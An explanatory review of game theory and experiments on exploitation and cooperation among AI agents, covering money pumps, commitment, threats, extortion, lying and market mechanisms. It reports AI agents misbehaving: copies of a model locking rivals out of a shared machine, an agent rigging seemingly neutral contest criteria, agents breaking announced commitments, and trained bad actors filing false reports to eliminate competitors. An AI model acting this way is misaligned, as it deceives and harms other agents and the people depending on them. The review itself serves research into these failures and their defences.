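A rational agent is safe from at least one kind of exploitation. Suppose a courier firm's program owns van A, and it prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer offers it C for A and one cent, and it accepts because it prefers C. The dealer then offers B for C and another cent, and finally A for B and a third cent. The program now has the van it started with and three cents less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be exploited this way, because its utilities rank the vans in a fixed order, so it refuses at least one of the trades.

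The dealer in this example can exploit the program only because the program's preferences are flawed, but a partner that can commit to a demand, make threats or lie can exploit even an agent whose preferences have no such flaw.

### Money pumps

If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one with the vans. Completeness means the agent can compare any two options. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the other possible outcome is the same in both cases. Continuity means the agent will give up a middling outcome for a gamble between a better and a worse one if the better one is likely enough, but not if the worse one is too likely. If breaking any of these conditions exposed an agent to a money pump, and developers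 removed such weaknesses from capable agents, capable agents would maximise expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects this argument as a prediction about AI systems roughly as capable as people. One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk. This may be foolish, but each penny reduces the risk, so the agent never suffers a sure loss.

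Capable agents may also have little reason to remove every inconsistency. Three company directors can each have consistent preferences while their majority votes form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), yet many boards in competitive markets decide by majority vote. Somebody can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and own the right goods. Consistency also takes computation and training effort. Bales suggests that a developer might do better to put that effort into improving the agent's understanding of financial markets, where better-informed traders could take its money without a money pump.

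His most important point for multi-agent systems is that people rarely exploit one another through inconsistent preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters supply false information, and states threaten force. These methods all work on agents that meet all four conditions. The money-pump argument is only about which offers in a given series an agent should accept. But strategic agents choose their offers based on what they expect the agent to do, and a rational agent can be easy to predict.

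### Offers that depend on trust

In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with a second agent, which decides whether to share the returns. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with the investor's first:

| | Second agent shares | Second agent keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Don't invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping the returns is the second agent's dominant strategy, since it gets 20 rather than 10 if the investor invests and 4 rather than 2 if the investor doesn't. The investor can work this out, so it doesn't invest, and both get 4 instead of 10. The second agent gets 6 less because the investor knows it is rational. A promise to share wouldn't change this on its own.

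An agent that could bind itself to share would do better. The investor would then expect 10 from investing and 6 from not investing, so it would invest. A public commitment by one agent works here because investing is the best response to an agent that shares. It doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner still defects. The investor doesn't have to be certain that the second agent will share. If it thinks this will happen with probability $q$, it expects $10q$ from investing and $4 + 2q$ from not investing, so it invests if $q$ is above one half.

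In the traveler's dilemma, both agents lose because each is sure that the other is rational. Each names a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise, the agent who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. The table shows an agent's payoff in dollars.

| Own price | Partner names $2 | Partner names $3 | Partner names $4 | Partner names $5 |
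| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| $4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| $5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Naming $4 is never worse than naming $5, and it is sometimes better, so a rational agent won't name $5. If each agent knows this about the other, $3 is never worse than $4, so neither names $4. If each also knows that the other has reasoned this far, $2 is better than $3. Both name $2 and get $2, although they could have had $5 each.

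The argument requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that each agent is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose instead that an agent thinks its partner will name $5 with probability $p$ and $2 otherwise. It expects $6p$ from naming $4 and $2 + 2p$ from naming $2, so it should name $4 if $p$ is above one half. Two agents that each think the other will probably name $5 naively can therefore earn $4 each, twice what they would earn with common knowledge of rationality.

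Nobody exploits anybody in these two games. The agents miss gains that less predictable or more trustworthy agents could have had.

### Yielding to whoever commits first

An agent known to give its best response is also easy to exploit. Suppose two firms' agents must divide four hours a day at a shared loading bay. Each can propose an equal split or insist on three hours. If both insist, they reach no agreement and neither uses the bay.

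| | Partner proposes an equal split | Partner insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose an equal split | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Insist | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

One firm removes the code that would let its agent accept less than three hours, and shows the other firm's agent that it has done so. The second agent can now get a payoff of 1 by yielding or 0 by insisting on more. If it maximises its utility, it yields. It hasn't made a mistake, and the deal meets the participation condition, but it gets half of what it would have got from an equal split.

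The first firm gained from committing only because it expected the second agent to yield. If the second agent had been known to refuse anything below two hours, the same commitment would have earned the first firm 0, and it would have done better to propose an equal split. The second agent's owner would therefore prefer an agent that didn't always give its best response, as long as the first firm learned this before committing. If both firms commit without seeing the other's choice, both get 0.

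Threats follow the same logic. Suppose an agent demands a payment of 1 from a rival and threatens to flood the rival's server if it refuses. The flood would leave the rival worse off by 3 and the attacker by 0.5. Once the rival has refused, the attacker gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a rational rival can ignore a threat from a rational attacker. But if the attacker has already set up a program that will flood the server automatically unless the rival pays, the rival does best to pay. Again, a known policy of never paying removes the reason to make the threat, but the rival loses 3 instead of 1 if the attacker commits anyway.

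Agents with incompatible demands may use force before they negotiate. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. In many runs, one agent settled the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes after a lockout. In several runs, the agents agreed to abide by the result of a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers conceded. A binding procedure can therefore replace force and still favour the agent that proposes it.

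### Extortion in repeated play

Repetition is the simplest mechanism for making cooperation worthwhile, but it also allows a subtle kind of exploitation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can control its partner's score, or the relation between the two scores, whatever the partner does.

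A simple example is an agent that cooperates with probability 0.75 after its partner cooperates and 0.25 after its partner defects. With the payoffs used throughout (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim), the partner averages 1.5 per round however it plays. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 in the current round. It also raises the probability that the agent cooperates in the next round by 0.5. Since the agent's cooperation always adds 2 to the partner's payoff, this produces an expected gain of 1, which cancels the loss.

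An extortioner instead fixes how the gains from cooperation are divided. One extortionate strategy has the following probabilities:

| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Partner's gain over 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated, cooperated | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0.3 | −1 | 2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
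| Defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner has to switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It stops cooperating with probability 0.2 after mutual cooperation and 0.7 after its partner defects on it, and it starts again with probability 0.5 after defecting on a cooperator. If $f$ stands for the share of rounds with each outcome, and the extortioner's move comes first, then

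$$0.2 f_{CC} + 0.7 f_{CD} = 0.5 f_{DC}.$$

The extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is $f_{CC} - f_{CD} + 2f_{DC}$, and its partner's is $f_{CC} + 2f_{CD} - f_{DC}$. Subtracting three times the second from the first gives $-2f_{CC} - 7f_{CD} + 5f_{DC}$, which is zero by the equation above. So the extortioner always gains three times as much as its partner.

The partner can't change this ratio, but it can change the size of the gains. It does best by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in five-sevenths of the rounds, which gives the partner about 1.43 per round and the extortioner about 2.29. If the partner always defects, both get 1. Tit-for-tat also leaves both with 1, because it keeps their scores equal in the long run and the ratio allows equal scores only at 1. An agent that simply learns which behaviour earns it the most will therefore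 learn to cooperate in every round, even though the extortioner gains more.

### Why extortion often fails

Two extortioners that meet earn only 1 each, since neither can gain three times as much as the other. This makes extortion hard to sustain in a population where owners copy the most successful agents. An unconditional cooperator among extortioners averages 1.43, while the extortioners around it mostly get 1. If these were the only two types, the population would settle at 60% cooperators and 40% extortioners. Tit-for-tat agents keep extortioners out more effectively, because they earn 2 from one another while an extortioner earns only 1 against them.

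Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found a similar result in simulated evolution. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, strategies that forgive some defections spread in all but the smallest populations and could replace uncooperative strategies of the Press and Dyson type.

Two exceptions matter for software. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that these strategies can be stable if the agents that use them can recognise one another. Copies of one program could do this easily, cooperating among themselves and extorting everyone else. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion also has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. If a marketplace's programs deal only with sellers' programs, for example,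 its extortioners never face each other.

People often refuse extortion even when giving in would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous, without telling them what they were playing against. The financial incentive to cooperate was similar in both cases, but the students cooperated in only 34% of rounds with extortionate programs, compared with 68% with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents but less than the generous programs, about 19 to 21 cents a round compared with about 24. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the harsher extortionate program lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9.

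Other experiments are less reassuring for designers. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. Once they had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may see no point in punishing a program that won't change. An AI agent trained only to maximise its own reward has even less reason to refuse to cooperate with such a program.

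Exploitation also depends on power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compared 13 players in a strong position who extorted their partners with 16 who didn't. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while both sides averaged 22.1 in groups without an extortioner. The total barely changed, so extortion here mostly moved money from the weak to the strong, and a designer who watched only the group's total would have missed it.

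In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people succeeded in extorting each other only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down when people attempted extortion.

Whether an agent can be extorted depends largely on which side adapts. Hilbe and colleagues note that an extortioner must keep its strategy fixed, or at least change it more slowly than its victim does. If the victim doesn't adapt, the extortioner can raise its score only by becoming fairer. Against a fixed tit-for-tat agent, for instance, it gets 1 by extorting and 2 by cooperating. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that resist in this way "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness. As in the loading bay example, each side hopes the other will adjust first.

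### False information

A rational agent chooses well given its beliefs, so another agent can exploit it by supplying false ones. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with a liar. A model made between ten and fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe except through the partly overlapping reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions, and nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable.

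The lies were detectable because they eventually contradicted honest reports. Anthropic compared the models with one policy that trusted every scout and another that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. On the routing task, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while accuracy fell to 62% for models in the smaller Sonnet family.

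This test was easier in one respect than many real situations, because the scout lied at a fixed rate whether or not anyone could catch it. A strategic liar would tell the truth about anything that others could check and save its lies for facts that only it could see, or for the decision with the highest stakes.

Other agents can also lie about what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then chose what to do. The announcements weren't binding. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

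No model was simply honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% of them in another, while GPT-5.2 ranged from 15% to 97% broken and Llama from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. (These plans are text that the models wrote, so they may not reveal how the models actually reached their decisions.)

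A broken announcement doesn't necessarily harm anyone. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Ordering the expensive meal is dominant because it raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8, but it lowers each of the others' by 1.2. Groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they averaged 2.99. Groups of GPT agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and got 2 each.

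The harm appeared when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A lone Llama agent that announced first averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, which got 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they got 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and hadn't closed after ten rounds. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as nonbinding. That explanation fits the harm from announcing last, but not the all-Llama groups, whose members neither kept their own announcements nor copied anyone else's. The payoffs also suggest that Llama partly defended itself. If its partners always ordered the expensive meal, the averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, compared with nearly all rounds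 with other Llamas.

Rationality would have protected Llama in this game, because an agent with a dominant strategy can ignore what others promise. An agent that ignored the announcements and followed that strategy would have averaged at least 2. The listener in Anthropic's test couldn't ignore the scouts, because they were its only source of information about the world and an agent can't disregard all evidence.

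### Self-sacrifice without an exploiter

Agents can also ruin themselves when nobody is trying to exploit them. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini et al., 2026) describes 30-round simulations in which five agents, running on small open models, spent energy on every token they generated. Larger models spent more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that ran out could do nothing until another agent donated some.

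When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own energy, nobody donated. The three smallest agents stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones soon ran out of energy. When the agents were told to maximise the group's total energy, the smaller ones began to revive the larger ones. One smaller agent used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened under the selfish goal.

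These donations did little even for the group. Under the shared goal, the two larger agents earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy for each unit they spent. The agents' average numbers of active rounds add up to 112 under the shared goal and 109 under the selfish one. None of the five agents earned as much as it spent under the shared goal, whereas the three small ones all earned more than they spent under the selfish goal. An agent that correctly maximised the group's energy would have left the larger agents inactive unless it expected them to do better in future.

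When Hansen and colleagues let agents spoil a job for everyone at a low cost, only one agent ever did so, four times in total. But the agents could also recommend actions to one another, and under the selfish goal they more often steered several others towards the same job, where those agents would have to split any reward. Some also asked for donations. With five runs per condition and models of at most 9 billion parameters, these results are only suggestive. They do show that an agent with an unselfish goal needs to check whether its help does any good, particularly if others can ask for it.

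### Defences and the conflicts they cause

An agent that always plays its best response can be pushed into bad deals, but most ways of protecting it also risk conflict with agents that were not trying to exploit it.

Commitment is the most useful defence when it makes an agent trustworthy, as in the trust game, and the most dangerous when it backs a demand. If agents at the loading bay can gain by committing first, each has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has learned much about the other. Rules can encourage commitments that build trust. For example, a contract that takes effect only when both agents sign lets the second agent in the trust game bind itself to share, but doesn't let either agent at the loading bay impose its demand. However, the contract can't stop an owner from privately changing its own agent's code.

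Conditional cooperation works without anybody's approval, but a tit-for-tat agent facing a determined extortioner gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 1.43. Accepting this loss is worthwhile if extortioners adapt, or if later partners learn that the agent doesn't give in. The agent gains nothing by accepting it against a fixed program that it will never meet again if nobody else observes the interaction. Accidental defections reduce the payoff from conditional cooperation further.

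Refusing unfair offers protects an agent in bargaining that happens only once. An agent that accepts any deal no worse than staying out would agree to the plan in which robot A does both jobs and robot B gets the whole benefit. Refusing everything below an equal split avoids this, but it also prevents deals whenever two honest agents disagree about what is fair. For example, one firm might think it deserves 2.5 of the four hours because it has more parcels to load.

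Refusing an unfair demand only some of the time can deter it while losing fewer deals than always refusing. Suppose two agents are dividing four hours, and one always offers an equal split but accepts a demand for three hours only 60% of the time. The other agent can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 hours from making that demand, which is less than the two hours it would get from an equal split. If it makes the demand anyway, the agents lose the deal 40% of the time instead of every time. The first agent can accept a demand for 2.5 hours up to 80% of the time without making the demand better than an equal split. But this policy deters only agents that know about it and believe it. Once a demand has been made, the first agent does better by accepting, so someone has to be able to confirm that it will really refuse.

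Verification is the natural defence against lies. Suppose a liar gains 1 if nobody checks its report and incurs a penalty of 4 if somebody does. Checking a little more than 20% of reports then makes lying unprofitable. Without a penalty, a caught liar loses nothing, so the agent would have to check every report. But if the checks deter all lies, a rational agent sees no benefit in spending resources on the next check and stops, which makes lying profitable again. The agent therefore needs a commitment or a rule to keep checking.

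More suspicion isn't always better. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help against liars but worsen the failure in its hidden-profile test, where groups tended to overlook facts that only one member knew. People deal with this by trusting some sources more than others, with the help of reputations and courts. Agents trained against exploiters may similarly become ruthless towards everyone.

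Existing experiments can't rank these defences, because most of them test one kind of exploiter against one kind of victim. A better test would give copies of the same model different defences and have each play against extortioners, agents committed to unfair demands, liars, honest agents with a different idea of fairness, and copies of itself. Researchers would have to record separately the gains lost to exploiters and the deals lost with honest partners, since a single average would depend on how common exploiters were in the test.

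They should also run every match twice, once with a fixed exploiter and once with one that learns. If learning exploiters soon become fair when they meet refusal, stubborn agents are worth what they lose by refusing. If exploiters hold out, as *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found when people earned a bonus for beating their partners, refusal mostly makes both agents lose. It would then be better for the designer to remove the bonus or let victims leave and find another partner.

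## Do AI agents cooperate when the rules make it pay?

Language models cooperate much more when the rules reward cooperation. How much more depends on the mechanism, and game theory is little help in predicting which mechanism will work best. With repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts, both mutual cooperation and universal defection are usually equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one a group will reach. It also assumes that agents choose their best response to one another, whereas a language model may follow a habit from its training or a hint in its prompt.

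### Four mechanisms in four games

The most direct comparison comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through a problem before answering) and one without. The models were told to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and agents could see what had happened in the last three rounds. The tests covered every combination of models three times and produced more than 50,000 decisions.

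To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that an agent gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's past rounds | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also showing the past of the partner's partners | 0.23 | – |
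| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a 0.8 chance of continuing, full cooperation is an equilibrium in all four games, so the gaps in the middle column come from how the models played. The margins of error are about 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain, but contracts clearly did better than reputation.

With contracts and mediation, agents don't have to risk cooperating first, and only one of them has to propose a good contract or mediator. The group voted on what its members proposed, so a weak model could adopt a stronger model's proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

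Under contracts, however, the models' average payoffs were unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Reputation failed in ways that the theory doesn't predict. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in their last round. These punishments may have made the punishers look like defectors. Longer records should prevent this, but they didn't help. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future gives agents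 less reason to protect their reputations.

### What simulated selection adds

Owners who see their agents lose money will probably replace them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, an evolutionary process in which strategies that earn more become more common. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies a model's share by $e^{0.1u}$, where $u$ is the model's average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one model keeps earning 0.5 more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by about 5% per step, or nearly 150-fold in 100 steps.

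Without a mechanism, this process removes the few cooperative agents, mainly GPT-4o, and payoffs fall from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that defect when they shouldn't or turn down good deals, and payoffs rise to about 1. A model that does well early may not do well later. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, when it faced a different mix of partners.

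This suggests that selfish competition can strengthen cooperation under good rules, but the simulation included only six existing models, so no owner could enter an agent built to exploit the others. The equal starting shares also matter, because in the earlier example of repeated play, selection would eliminate conditional cooperators that started below 25% of the population.

The experiments also used tiny games with known payoffs, in which agents could see every defection and couldn't break a contract. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and three runs per combination are too few to conclude much about any particular pair.

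### The ranking in a marketplace

Contracts did much worse in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), which simulated a marketplace of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. Agents therefore had to barter with their neighbours, any of whom could take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompt told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. Saboteurs that always cheated joined after 50, 100 and 150 rounds, eventually making up 16 of the 34 agents.

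The table shows the average honest agent's total utility over each period.

| Rules added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
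| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a filing fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market did fairly well without added rules because agents met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered how each had behaved. The other rows therefore show the effect of adding each rule to a market that already had repetition.

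Contracts probably did badly because they took so much effort. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, agents agreed on one contract and then played. Here they had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, and they completed only 2,717 trades, versus 12,563 when they could only talk. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Mediation took a single action per trade and charged no fee, and if both sides used it, neither could cheat.

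Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for punishment to free-riding, since an agent had to give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from a cheat. But free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because if agents had just declined to punish, the market would have worked like the one without added rules. Instead, their utility was 41% lower than in that market even before the first saboteur arrived. They may have wasted utility on punishing one another.

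Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with language models and tested six versions of their instructions in the mediated market. The most harmful saboteurs made tempting offers that they didn't honour and spread rumours that nobody could check. For example, they would cite a real trade and then claim that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. This cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350, but the market kept working. Ng and Shen didn't test an unmediated market under the same attack, so it isn't clear how much the mediator helped.

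Each result comes from a single run. One set of saboteurs accidentally raised honest agents' utility by 217, which is more than the gap between mediation and the runner-up. The large differences in the table are therefore more believable than the exact ranking.

### Bank runs and other coordination problems

Agents can also fail to cooperate where cooperation is already an equilibrium. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, a borrower with eight creditors, and a crowdfunding campaign that needed 14 of its 15 investors. The depositors' situation resembles a stag hunt. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a loss, which gave the others more reason to withdraw.

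Each of the seven models had five runs for each combination of setting and rules. All the agents in a run used the same model. The table shows how many of the 35 runs for each combination succeeded.

| Rules | Bank survives | Borrower repays | Project launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No communication or commitments | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid promises to stay | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid promises to stay | 25 | 22 | 30 |
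| Coalitions that agents form themselves | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Fu and colleagues chose conditions under which both success and failure were possible, so we can infer little about real banks from the failure rates. The improvement from commitments is more informative, and it persisted when the researchers made conditions easier or harder.

Promising depositors a bonus worked less well than asking them without offering one, partly because the promised bonuses added to the bank's debts. The bonus also depended on the bank's survival, so unlike a promise to compensate lone stag hunters, it didn't protect depositors from the failure they feared.

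Early commitment also seems to matter. Across the settings, 82% of runs succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, since more confident agents would be more likely both to commit early and to stay.

The model mattered at least as much as the rules. With coalitions, five models saved the bank in all 25 of their runs, while the two GPT models saved it in 1 of 10. A designer who tested the coalition rule on only one model could conclude that it always works or that it rarely does.

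### Rules that agents use against each other

An enforcement mechanism gives selfish agents a new way to harm their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents had to follow rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report violations. In the simplest version, a single report permanently removed an agent.

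Half of the agents were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt created some by training a model on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code and harmful advice, and others by telling a model to win at all costs. They told the trained agents to follow the rules and didn't train them to abuse reports. But in the marketing and chatbot simulations, the trained agents still filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

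The system had to get better at distinguishing true reports from false ones. Harsher punishment would not have helped, because no penalty deters cheating if honest agents are just as likely to suffer it.

In the fishery, the trained bad actors' reports were mostly accurate. Removing any competitor helps an advertiser, but a fishing crew gains most from removing crews that overfish. A designer can therefore expect reports to be more honest where the reporter benefits from stopping the violation itself. However, agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too.

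Ye and Steinhardt's better mechanisms estimate each agent's reliability from its whole history and penalise repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best of them removed the same share of bad agents as the simple rule but only half as many good ones. No version was best in every setting.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Some researchers worry that models will cooperate less as they get better at reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies for this trend, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors. In the second, agents played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Ng and Shen report that contribution rates in this game were 69% to 94% for traditional models and 27% to 63% for reasoning models, whose reasoning often led them to free-ride.

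Tewolde and colleagues found that models can defect consistently without reasoning first. Without a mechanism, Gemini did so whether or not it could reason first, and so did Qwen, which isn't a reasoning model. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which could lead them to behave the same way.

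Defecting was also the correct choice, since the models were told to maximise their own points in a game that rewards defection. A more useful comparison comes from games that reward cooperation, where reasoning made little difference to Gemini. It averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it under repetition, and 0.87 and 0.85 under mediation. This evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that mechanisms are still worth using with models that reason.

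### Habits that ignore the stakes

A group can cooperate without responding to incentives. To detect this, researchers have to change the incentives and see whether the agents' behaviour changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this in 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability $p$ that everyone loses whatever they have kept.

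If the agents split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. The group should therefore meet the target if $p$ is above one half and pay nothing if it is below. In the original experiment, human groups met the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

The table shows what the average agent paid in groups where every agent was the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt also said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

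| Model | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster even when the risk of it was zero. Stating the goal stopped most of these payments, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay 20 at a 10% risk, but no attitude to risk explains paying at zero risk. Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain the results either, because three of the models contributed about the same amount whatever the risk, even though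 they could usually identify in separate questions which strategy paid more at each level.

These habits can work well among copies of one model and fail when different models are mixed. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, and the Gemini agents contributed exactly their fair shares, which left no surplus to cover the shortfall.

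Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among the models, and the outcome depended on population size. When the whole population was six agents playing at one table, the agent that contributed least earned the most, so selection favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, the selected groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed across tables, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, because a table full of shirkers earned less than other tables. Tewolde and colleagues' simulation treats the population as unlimited, so it has no such small-group effect. An owner who promotes the best earner within each small team may therefore select for shirking even where selection across the whole market would favour cooperation.

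Agents' behaviour can also change without a change in incentives. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with ten runs for each of four small, older models. Each agent had 10 units per round, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6. Contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 units when agents were asked after each round what others usually contributed and what people ought to contribute, and were then reminded of their answers. Letting agents talk raised contributions by 2.3 units for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 for Llama, but had little reliable effect when agents also answered the questions.

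Neither change alters what a contribution earns, so neither should matter to an agent that cares only about its payoff in the current round. But the prompts gave each agent a random leaning between self-interest and fairness, so the results show how to encourage partly cooperative agents, not how to restrain selfish ones. Muralidharan and colleagues also let agents rate one another and choose partners, but fewer than 1% of agents were excluded, so exclusion was little threat.

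### Higher scores without better results

A mechanism can reward only what its designer can measure, and agents can improve that measure without helping the group. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used several social metrics in Cleanup, the game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A language model wrote a program to control ten agents, received the results and revised the program three times. Some versions of the model received only the average reward, while others also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

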